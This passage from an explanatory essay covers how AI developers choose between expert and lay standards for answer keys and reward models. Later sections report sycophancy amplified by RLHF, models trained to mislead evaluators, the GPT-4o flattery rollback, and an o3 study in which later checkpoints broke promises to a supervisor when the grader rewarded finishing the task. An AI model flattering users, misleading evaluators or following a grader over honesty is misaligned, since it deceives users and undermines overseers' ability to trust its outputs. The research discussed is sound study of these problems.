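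Whether these rules for doctors also apply to chatbots is a separate question, but clinicians and patients can divide the work of writing an answer key in the same way. Clinicians list the reasonable treatments, with the risks of each and their likelihood. People who might face the decision say which risks they would want to know about before choosing, and clinicians check that the answer describes those risks correctly. The patient panel shouldn't consist only of people who suffered a complication, because hindsight would make almost any risk seem worth mentioning.

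Including patients' priorities in the answer key also helps balance completeness against ease of reading. An answer that lists forty side effects may satisfy a physician's rubric, but few patients will finish it. The model can use patients' priorities to decide which risks to put first and which to leave out. A small risk to the voice may be trivial to most people but decisive for a singer, so the key can also give credit to an answer that asks what matters to the patient.

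## Choosing which standard the model should follow

When a conflict persists despite new raters, a clearer question and an explanation of the rule, there are usually four positions on which standard to use: to follow the experts, to follow ordinary people, to follow the norms of the model's role, or to keep both answers and choose between them based on context.

### Expert rules first

The main argument for following experts is that training removes errors. Someone who has studied probability has likely learned why it is wrong to believe that a run of losses makes a win more likely (the gambler's fallacy). Most ordinary raters haven't been taught this, which may be the only reason they disagree with the expert.

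Some training does improve everyday reasoning. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett followed graduate students in four subjects. Psychology and medical students became much better at applying statistics to everyday problems, and psychology, medical and law students got better at reasoning with "if-then" statements. Chemistry students improved at neither. But teaching people a rule directly doesn't guarantee that they will use it. In *Pragmatic Versus Syntactic Approaches to Training Deductive Reasoning* (1986), Cheng, Holyoak and colleagues found that students barely improved on a standard test of "if-then" reasoning after a semester of logic.

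Philosophers have argued about the value of their own training. They often test theories against verdicts on imaginary cases, such as whether it is wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. Surveys showed that ordinary people's verdicts shift with irrelevant details, such as which case they read first. Some philosophers replied that trained philosophers wouldn't make this mistake, and that nobody tests physics by polling people who have never studied it. This reply is known as the expertise defense.

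In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities moral cases in different orders. The order changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as the other groups'. It also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so a written rule based on those endorsements could have depended on which case came first.

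In a 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This didn't reduce the bias, and philosophers who reported expertise on the issue did no better than the rest. Horvath and Wiegmann (2022), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested ethicists and laypeople for five biases and did find a small advantage for the ethicists on some of them.

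These experiments are evidence against relying on a philosopher's immediate verdict just because a philosopher gave it. They are weaker evidence against codified rules, which have often survived years of written criticism from people trying to prove them wrong. Some of these rules can also be applied without good intuitions, as when a logician checks a truth table.

Kahneman and Klein (2009) argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that an expert's judgment deserves trust only if the field has regular patterns and the expert gets feedback good enough to learn them. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for colds may have plenty of experience, but the feedback is misleading because almost every patient gets better and would have done so without the drug. Only trials that compare treated and untreated patients can correct that impression. An answer key should therefore rest on such trials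 where they exist, even if a panel of experienced doctors remembers different results.

Experts can also be right about a rule but apply it where they shouldn't, which is a harder problem for this position. A logician might do this by applying the truth table to Mary's promise. The judgments of people who use such sentences every day are better evidence of what she meant.

### Ordinary judgment first

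In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that ordinary people's intuitions about reasoning can't be wrong wholesale. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The evidence for a rule of reasoning is, in the end, that it fits the judgments people make about particular arguments without having learned a theory.
2. Psychologists who want to describe people's underlying ability to reason must rely on those same judgments.
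3. The correct rules and the rules behind ordinary reasoning therefore rest on the same evidence, so they can't come apart.
4. When people seem to break the rules in an experiment, something such as limited memory has interfered, or they lack some special training, or the experimenter has applied the wrong rule.

Cohen took grammar as his model. Native speakers stumble over long sentences, but they can hardly all be wrong about the basic grammar of their own language. He and other critics also defended people's answers to the taxi problem against the textbook solution.

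The philosopher Stephen Stich argued that a rule can fit people's judgments and still be incorrect. In *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980), he and the psychologist Richard Nisbett pointed out that many people accept the gambler's fallacy both in particular cases and as a general principle. A nineteenth-century logic textbook even taught the fallacy, claiming that a face of a die becomes more likely to come up the longer it fails to appear. The textbook's principle fit its author's judgments about particular cases, but both were wrong. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985), Stich used this argument against Cohen and argued that people's underlying ability to reason could itself contain bad rules.

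Stich and Nisbett suggested using the considered judgments of experts as the standard instead. Stich later gave up that suggestion too, and in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) argued for assessing ways of reasoning by how well they help people get what they value.

Cohen's argument is strongest where only people's judgments and habits could show that a rule is wrong, as is roughly the case in grammar. Beliefs about dice and syllogisms can be checked in other ways. Anyone can record a few thousand throws and see that an "overdue" face comes up no more often than the others, and a single counterexample, such as the one about lizards, shows that a syllogism is invalid however many people accepted it.

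Kraus and Kroll also defend ordinary judgment on more practical grounds. They argue that when end users need to agree with a model's decisions, developers should train and evaluate the model on those users' preferences. Their examples include detecting toxic comments and picking out the main points of a meeting. A meeting summary that an expert approves is of little use to the attendees if they think it missed the point.

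Kraus and Kroll don't apply this to every task. They borrow a scale from research on coding media content:

| Kind of task | Example | What disagreement usually means |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is on the surface | Counting how often "Susan" appears in a document | Someone made a mistake |
| Raters look for a pattern that guidelines can define fairly well | Saying what an image shows | The image may be ambiguous |
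| Raters draw on their own beliefs and experience | Identifying sexist or political language | People hold different views |

They would resolve disagreement on tasks like counting and preserve it on the others, after removing careless errors. This makes the argument much more plausible than a general rule that users are always right. But legal and medical questions don't fit neatly on the scale. People draw on their own beliefs when they judge whether a promise binds a landlord, but a court's answer doesn't depend on those beliefs.

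The argument also depends on the assumption that the decision affects only the users, but it often affects other people too. Everyone in an office may be happy with a filter that misses insults against a minority, except the two people who receive the insults. A panel chosen to represent typical users would probably include neither of them.

### Human answers as a measure of ability

Some researchers instead use ordinary people's answers to measure whether a model can reason or understand language at all. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn against two mistakes in this practice.

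A model can fail a test even if it has the ability the test was designed to measure. In an experiment on verbs in nested clauses, people did better than language models, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

The other mistake is to dismiss a model's success because the model works differently from a person. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no human uses that method. Memorizing a table of sums isn't enough, because the model will fail on new numbers. Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers have to start from human abilities when deciding what to look for, but they don't think a model must match those abilities to count as competent.

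This weakens one common argument for an ordinary key. If a model says that Mary's sentence leaves Paul's payment open, disagreeing with most people doesn't prove that it reasons badly. But Millière and Rathkopf define good performance as meeting "some normative standard of success on a task", and someone still has to supply that standard. They also explicitly say they aren't discussing whether developers should make models more like people. If the task is to predict what a listener will take Mary to mean, human answers belong in the key because they are what the model has to predict.

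### Role first

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers shouldn't aim to satisfy anyone's preferences, whether those of the user, the developer or humanity as a whole, because preferences leave out much of what people value and some are unacceptable. It argues that a model should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate and agree on those standards.

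This is why the same model can properly give different answers in different jobs. A tutor in a logic course should teach the truth table, but a mediator between Mary and Paul should ask what each of them thought the promise meant. A role can also combine standards. A good pharmacist relies on trials for what a drug does and on the customer for which side effects would be hardest to live with, and refuses some requests because they would harm other people.

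One difficulty is that a general-purpose assistant may act as a tutor, an editor and something like a nurse within ten minutes, and users rarely announce the change. A bigger difficulty is that teachers, patients and tenants have seldom negotiated with a developer over what they should be able to expect from a chatbot, so in practice the developer mostly writes the standards alone. Calling the result a "role" can then make a company's choice look like a social agreement.

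Existing roles can also have bad norms. The obstetrician in the Montgomery case followed a habit that some colleagues shared. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reasonably reply that pregnant women also have a stake in the role and would hardly have agreed to a norm of not telling them. But someone has to imagine or organize that agreement, and people with different interests may imagine different ones.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

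The published rules for two of the most widely used families of models lean toward the role-first position, with elements of the others.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: models should stay faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and act with care. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Acting with care includes following "relevant social and professional norms", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That phrase covers both ordinary and expert standards but doesn't rank them, so a developer still has to decide which norms are relevant to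 a given question.

The Model Spec also covers who gets to choose. Its chain of command puts OpenAI's own firm rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds an application, then those of the user. In an example from an earlier edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a developer has set the model up as an algebra tutor that gives hints. A student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, and in the approved reply the model keeps tutoring. By the same logic, a developer who builds a logic tutor can make the truth table its standard, and a student who prefers the everyday reading can't overrule that.

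When the developer hasn't set a standard, OpenAI tells the model to consider the intent and context behind the user's words. In an example from the same edition, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. In the approved reply, the model says that some people believe in her and some don't. OpenAI marks a flat "no" as a violation, even though it is literally correct, because a parent may be asking with a child listening. This example is a poor guide to medicine or law, where people need the facts even if they are disappointing.

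Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) is a longer description of the character and behavior that the company wants from its model Claude. The January 2026 text touches on all three kinds of standard:

- On professional standards, Anthropic suggests that Claude ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, and then adjust for the ways in which Claude differs from a person.
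- On experts, it describes truth-seeking as something that can take courage, including the courage to disagree with them.
- On moral words, it explains that by "good" or "ethical" it generally means whatever those words normally mean, and it leaves open what that turns out to be.

Anthropic also wants Claude to adjust moral principles and intuitions in light of each other, which is close to the method Cohen relied on. And it wants Claude to suspect its own reasoning, however convincing each step looks, when the conclusion seriously conflicts with basic values that most people share. This gives ordinary judgment a good deal of authority over ethical questions, though not the same authority over questions about drug doses.

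Both companies prefer judgment to detailed rules, which makes it harder to predict how a particular conflict will be resolved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so neither a model nor a reader can learn from them what to do when considerations conflict, as they do in conflict items. The documents also describe what the companies want, and the models may behave differently. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude’s new constitution* that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the text.

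### Keeping both answers

The remaining position is to stop using a single set of correct answers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can represent more than one view. The model can present the range of reasonable answers in one reply, adopt a particular perspective when asked, or give answers that match the distribution of views in a population.

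For the lawn question, a model of the first type would explain that Mary's words don't settle the matter but that she probably meant Paul wouldn't get paid. A model of the second type would give the logical answer to a logic student and the everyday answer to Paul. A model of the third type would say "no" about 88% of the time, which is useful for simulating a survey, but someone who asks once would get an answer that depends partly on chance.

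Keeping both answers preserves information that would be lost with a single label and lets a developer change the standard later without hiring new raters. It is also useful because people ask similar-sounding questions for different reasons.

But a pluralist still has to decide which views to include. Many people believe the gambler's fallacy, but a reply that presented it as one reasonable view of dice would be bad. Listing two answers can also leave the hardest part, choosing between them, to users who asked because they didn't know how to choose. If the model instead picks whichever standard seems to suit the user, it may tell tenants that the law favors them and tell landlords the opposite. So pluralism needs another principle to decide when both standards are legitimate and which one fits the context.

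### Five questions for choosing a standard

The four positions conflict less when each is applied to a narrower question. Experts are a good source on what a rule requires and, where the evidence is good, on whether it works, while ordinary people are a good source on what they mean and what matters to them. The role helps show which the user needs, and a plural key is useful when the user may need both. A team can apply this to a conflict item by asking five questions in order.

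1. What is the task for? The team should write down who will use the answer and for what. If the item can't be matched to a purpose, it needs rewriting before it needs a standard.
2. What makes the rule right? If the rule defines a technical term, the definition decides, provided the user is asking about that term. If an authority enacted the rule, its text and the way courts or officials apply it decide. If the rule rests on evidence about what works, the evidence decides, and if it describes what people say, speakers do.
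3. Who bears the cost of an error? When only the user does, the user's priorities should count for a lot. When other people share the cost, the user's approval isn't enough. The team should also compare the costs of erring in each direction.
4. Did the conflict survive explanation? If ordinary raters come around, the key should follow the rule. If they still disagree, the team should check whether they are rejecting the rule or answering a question the rule doesn't cover.
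5. Can the model state both answers? If so, it can say which standard each one belongs to. A spam filter or a yes-or-no test can't do this, so the team has to pick one answer or drop the item.

A user's purpose can change which question the model should answer, but not the facts. A drug doesn't work just because someone wants to hear that it does, so the second question can take priority over a user's wishes.

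Stating both answers has a cost too, because replies get longer and less clear. Let q be the chance that the model misjudges which standard the user wants, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of the extra length. Then it is worth giving both when

q × L > c

Suppose one user in twenty wants the strict reading of a sentence, and getting only the everyday reading would confuse that user for ten minutes. The expected loss is 0.05 × 10 minutes, or 30 seconds, so an extra sentence giving the strict reading is worth including if it takes five seconds to read. If the confusion would last only one minute, the expected loss is three seconds, and the model should leave the sentence out. Nobody will know these numbers exactly, but rough guesses are often enough to show whether the expected loss is larger than the reading time.

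### "If" in a logic course and in a chat

A student in a logic course asks whether Paul got the $50. The student is learning the material conditional, and the rule is right by definition, so the answer is that we can't tell from Mary's sentence. The other answer would lose the student a mark and perhaps leave a lasting misunderstanding. A good tutor could add that most listeners would take Mary to mean "only if", which explains why the textbook answer feels strange.

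Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "My boss said that if I finish the report by Friday, I can have Monday off. I finished it on Saturday. Do I have Monday off?" This person wants to know what the boss meant, and the best evidence is how people who make and hear such offers understand them. Explaining the truth table for "if" would be correct but would hardly help. The model should say "probably not" and suggest asking the boss. This is also the safer answer, since turning up unnecessarily is better than missing work without permission.

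Even in a chat, the strict reading is sometimes a better default than the everyday one. Suppose a sign on a machine reads, "If the red light is on, do not touch the panel." The light is off, and a worker asks whether the panel is safe. Many listeners would infer that it is. But the sign only covers the case where the light is on, and the bulb may have burned out. Reading "if" as "only if" here could lead to a fatal electric shock. The model should give the strict answer, that the sign leaves the question open, and tell the worker to follow the site's safety procedure to check that the power is off.

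The standard of correctness has to depend on what the person will do with the answer. A developer would therefore be wrong to simply train the model to use logic in courses and ordinary judgment in conversations.

### Singular "themselves"

Suppose a user asks whether "Someone has locked themselves out" is good English. Grammar rules describe usage, and many speakers use this form and consider it correct on reflection. The model should therefore say yes, perhaps noting that some readers still object to it in formal writing.

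If the same user is preparing an article for a publisher, the model should follow the publisher's house style, because the publisher now sets the rules. The model should ask which style applies, because the major guides have differed on singular "they". The American Psychological Association has endorsed it since 2019. *The Chicago Manual of Style* advised against its general use in formal writing in the 2017 edition and accepted it in 2024. A 2018 benchmark based on Chicago would therefore mark as wrong many ordinary sentences that Chicago now accepts.

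An error usually does little harm, but the harm is uneven. A student with a strict examiner may lose a mark if the model doesn't mention the objection to singular "they". Training the model on an answer key that labels the form as an error would teach it to correct people whose English is fine, including people who use "they" for themselves. A grammar checker that can only choose whether to underline should leave the form alone unless the user has selected a style that forbids it.

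### A tenant asks whether a promise binds

A landlord tells a tenant, "I won't raise your rent this year." Three months later, the tenant gets a letter announcing an increase and asks a chatbot whether the promise binds the landlord.

Most people would probably say that a landlord's promise binds him even if the tenant gave nothing in return, in the sense that he ought to keep it. Under the traditional rule in English and American contract law, however, a promise generally isn't enforceable unless the other side gave something in exchange for it. Explaining this rule would probably persuade many people that a court might not enforce the promise, but not that the landlord may break it. Both answers can be right, because "binds" has a moral sense and a legal one.

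The tenant has to decide whether to pay, so the model's main answer should follow the law. The model should also give the moral answer in a sentence, partly because an appeal to fairness may persuade the landlord when a legal threat wouldn't. But giving only the moral answer could lead the tenant to withhold rent and face eviction.

A model that recited only the traditional rule could do harm in the other direction, since the law has exceptions. In the *High Trees* case of 1947, a landlord had halved the rent on a block of London flats during the war, when many were empty, and the tenant had given nothing in return. The judge, Alfred Denning, held that the full rent was due again once the flats had filled. But he said that the landlord couldn't have gone back on the promise for the war years, because the tenant had acted on it. American courts also sometimes enforce a promise that someone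 has reasonably relied on.

A good answer therefore asks where the tenant lives, whether the lease already fixes the rent for the year, whether the promise is in writing, and whether the tenant did anything because of it, such as turning down another apartment. Legal experts should write this part of the answer key and label it with a date and jurisdiction. If local judges often side with tenants in such disputes, the key should also credit an answer that mentions this. A key that gives only a yes or no on whether the promise is binding would be wrong for a large share of the people who ask.

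### A patient wants antibiotics for a cold

A woman has had a cold for three days and wants antibiotics because she has to give a speech on Saturday. The rule against prescribing them rests on evidence. *Antibiotics for the common cold and acute purulent rhinitis* (Kenealy and Arroll, 2013) reviewed trials in which people with colds took either antibiotics or a placebo. The antibiotics didn't make symptoms less likely to persist, and adults who took them had more than twice the risk of side effects.

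Unnecessary antibiotic use also harms other people, because it encourages resistant bacteria that can spread. Her willingness to accept the side effects therefore isn't enough to justify using the drug, though it would be a strong reason if the drug helped and could harm only her.

She may be asking for antibiotics because she doesn't know that they don't work against viruses, which cause colds. Only about half of respondents knew this in a 2022 European Commission survey. Some patients will change their minds when they learn it. Others will say that antibiotics worked last time, and the model can explain that the cold was going to end anyway. Either way, the answer key shouldn't include "antibiotics might help" as a second legitimate answer. OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises like the one in this request, according to its *Model Release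 Notes*.

Patients' approval would be a risky reward for training a model to advise on antibiotics. *Antibiotic prescribing and patient satisfaction in primary care in England* (Ashworth, White and colleagues, 2016) found that patients were less satisfied with practices that prescribed fewer antibiotics. The study can't show that lower prescribing caused the dissatisfaction, but a model trained on similar ratings could well learn to give in to patients who want antibiotics they don't need.

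She is still the best judge of what she needs the answer to do. She is worried about her speech, and a reply that says only "antibiotics don't treat viruses" doesn't address that. Clinicians should decide which remedies and warnings a good answer contains, including when to see a doctor in case it isn't a cold, for instance if she has trouble breathing or is no better after ten days. The patient's part of the answer key should cover whether the reply helps her with Saturday's speech. The reply could suggest ways to ease a sore throat, ask whether a microphone is available, and ask whether a stuffy nose would bother her more than a medicine that might make her drowsy on stage.

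## Training a model toward the chosen standard

Once a team has chosen a standard, it needs ratings that follow that standard, and whether it gets them depends largely on the instructions it gives raters. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two designs. A prescriptive design asks raters to apply a given rule, whatever they think of it. A descriptive design asks raters for their own views and records how those views vary.

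To compare the designs, they had 60 people, in groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 74% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

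The group given the short definition nominally had a rule to apply, but its members agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their own opinions did. A team could easily make the same mistake in law. If it gives crowdworkers a one-sentence definition and asks whether a promise is legally binding, it will probably collect their opinions about promises and label them as legal judgments.

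Prescriptive labels can train a model to apply one rule consistently, which a company needs to enforce its content policy. Ordinary raters can supply these labels if the guidelines are detailed enough, so an expert standard doesn't always require expert raters. But the labels don't show what the raters believe, so they can't train a model to predict how a jury or a customer will react. High agreement among raters also doesn't make the rule a good one, as the coding scheme for television violence showed.

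Descriptive labels can train a model to predict how a population, or a group within it, would judge an item, though representing a population can take dozens or hundreds of raters per item. They are a poor basis for training a model to follow one policy. Taking the majority label on every item produces a policy of sorts, but nobody can check it or object to it because nobody wrote it down.

When raters disagree about how to apply a rule, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and the team can fix both, but differences in raters' own views may be what the team wanted to record. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of preference ratings, kept only the three ratings that agreed most for each pair of responses. This is a reasonable way to remove mistakes if everyone is applying the same rule, but if raters are giving their own views, it removes minority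 views before training starts.

### How ratings turn into behavior

Once a reward model has learned to reproduce the raters' choices, training makes the main model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the main model from changing too much.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze how this kind of training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects raters' biases. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favors higher rewards, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

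Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure colds, and 60% of raters prefer a reply that agrees to one that corrects the mistake. The gap in reward is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If the model can give only these two replies, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5 to the power of β. Here is what happens to a model that agreed 20% of the time before training:

| β | How often the model agrees after training |
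|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

When a modest majority of raters prefers one kind of answer, the model can therefore learn to give that kind almost every time. This makes ordinary preference training the wrong method for a developer who wants the model's answers to match the distribution of views in a population.

Real reward models often have this kind of bias. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that gave in to the user and 64 that didn't, then scored them with public reward models. On 30 to 40% of the questions, the replies that gave in scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger batch made giving in more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

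Researchers have proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. They derived it mathematically but haven't tested it in training. A team using it would need a reliable way to detect agreement and an answer key from someone who knows which beliefs are false.

### Assertive answers and the errors they hide

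Raters' approval is most likely to diverge from correctness when errors take effort to find. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of models' answers and another group mark specific errors. A refusal to answer lowered the quality rating far more than a factual error did.

The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative, and collected ratings of 1,500 answers. They also checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers tended to miss factual errors, especially when an answer sounded assertive. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, since a confident tone is appropriate when a model can answer reliably. The evidence that training on human preferences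 makes models more assertive was preliminary and came mainly from one model, Llama 2.

Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the best available. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the researchers put those words before the right answer instead, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

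Reward models can also introduce such biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favored answers with jargon and vague statements more than people did. So even a team that collects careful ratings can end up with a reward that its raters wouldn't endorse.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias against hedging by finding and removing the direction in a reward model's internal numbers that corresponds to hedging. But corrections can go too far. Developers tried to stop several newer reward models from favoring long answers, and some of these models now penalize correct answers for being wordy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias at a time tends to shift the pressure to other biases.

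The bias against hedging is a particular problem for a team that wants the model to give both answers to a conflict item. The reply "Mary's words don't settle it, but she probably meant that Paul wouldn't get paid" is right in many settings, but it could easily lose to a flat "no".

### An experiment on approval without accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how reliably people's approval indicated correctness before and after a model was trained. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Evaluators earned more for correct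 decisions and didn't know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Change in approval | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Answers like those that chat users prefer | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories | Arguments like those that had convinced earlier evaluators | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
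| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three versions. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points in the version that used chat users' preferences. After training, the model was better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

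*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later reported serious flaws in the setup. The reward models for the story task never received the story, so they had no way to check answers against it. The model in training received only a short opening excerpt, which by GPT-4o's estimate was too little to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. Training therefore couldn't teach the model to be right, only to sound right.

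Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with chat users' preferences, using full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators or retrain on the other two rewards. The programming task was less affected, with roughly 30% of its problem descriptions cut short. The original researchers told them that limiting the information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't read everything either.

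The original numbers are therefore a poor estimate of how much ordinary preference training misleads people. But they show what can happen when neither the model nor the reward has the information that determines whether an answer is correct. A team could recreate those conditions by asking crowdworkers to rate legal answers without the statute, or medical answers without the patient's medication list.

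### The GPT-4o update that pleased too much

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that gave ordinary users' approval more influence over the model. It had to reverse the update within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In one example Lambert gives, a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

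OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its models learn from several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

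Another weakness of thumbs-up ratings is that they come from the person who asked the question, whereas hired raters mostly judge answers to other people's questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this increases sycophancy, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it, but they haven't tested this.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. So users' approval helped both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked. The experts applied a different standard, which gave them a chance of noticing problems that couldn't be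 seen in users' ratings.

OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28. It then promised to add sycophancy to its release tests, to let behavior problems block a release even when user ratings are good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. The company kept using user ratings, and had reason to, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Models that follow the grader

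Grading a model by one standard may not teach it the other. For example, a legal model rewarded for following the codified rules may not also learn to care whether tenants understand its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it will. For that paper, researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research studied four versions of the model o3, saved at different points in one training run that included no safety training.

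A grader mostly rewards what a model's developers want, so it is usually impossible to tell which of the two the model is following. The researchers separated them by training copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded single quotation marks in code and company leaders who wanted double ones, while another's described the reverse. The copies differed in no other way, so a difference in the code they wrote showed whether the grader's rewards or the leaders' wishes influenced them more.

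On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, both against users and against company leaders. The versions differed comparatively little when the documents involved a conflict between users and leaders and left out the grader. This makes it less likely that later versions were just better at learning from documents.

The researchers also tried a conflict with higher stakes, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

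| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the documents, company leaders always wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was very honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and mostly dishonest when it believed that only its developers wanted honesty. In the second case, it broke the promise about as often as it had before reading any documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded honesty accounts for most of the difference between the two cases.

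These results come from a single training run, and the trend was weaker and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. Training on the documents may also have changed the copies in other ways. The study concerned coding style and broken promises, so applying it to experts and the public is an extrapolation, but it seems reasonable because an expert rubric and a panel of users can both serve as graders.

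Good behavior on ordinary items may be weak evidence that a model has learned the standard its developers intended. A legal model that has learned to satisfy its rubric and one that has learned to help tenants will give the same answer whenever a clear explanation earns full marks. Only items where the two goals conflict can tell the models apart, so a team should keep some of these out of training and use them as a test. Even this test isn't foolproof, since Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognized a conflict between the grader and users as a test and favored the users for that reason.

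It is safer to reward the model directly for what the team wants. In the legal example, the team would reward explanations that tenants turn out to understand.

### Preference data from experts and from the crowd

To reward both standards, a team needs a record of who gave each rating. MultiPref, the dataset Jha used to compare experts and crowdworkers, has 10,461 pairs of answers, each rated by two crowdworkers and two experts with graduate degrees in relevant fields. Because the dataset keeps every rating separate, a developer can train one reward model on the experts' choices and another on the crowdworkers'. Many datasets don't allow this. Jha tried two others and had to drop both, one because it published only combined scores and the other because no two people had rated the same item.

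Even with MultiPref, the disagreement between experts and crowdworkers is easily lost. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of how to train reward models, used one randomly chosen rating per pair for training and the majority's label for testing, and ignored ties. If both experts prefer answer A and both crowdworkers prefer B, the vote is two to two, which presumably counts as a tie. The pairs on which the groups disagree most clearly would then drop out of the test, while the training data would include some of them with the experts' label and some with the crowdworkers'.

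Expert labels can also depend on which experts give them. In a second dataset, Jha compared two groups of experts, the makers of a benchmark and the experts they had recruited. On items where each group agreed internally, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time, close to the 9.2% for experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref. The comparison is rough because the questions and models were different, but hiring different experts might change a team's data about as much as replacing them with crowdworkers.

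### Mixing two rewards

The simplest way to use both kinds of rating is to take a weighted average. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 with experts and 0.5 with ordinary raters, while B scores 0.4 and 0.8. If the experts' weight is w and the ordinary raters' weight is 1 − w, the combined scores are

A: 0.9w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.4w

B: 0.4w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.4w

A scores higher only if 0.8w is more than 0.3, so the experts' weight must exceed 0.375. At a weight of 0.40, A leads by 0.66 to 0.64, and at 0.35, B leads by the same margin. Intensive training can make a model strongly favor the higher-scoring answer even when the gap is that small. A new signal could therefore change a model's behavior without anyone deciding to abandon the old standard, though OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used for GPT-4o.

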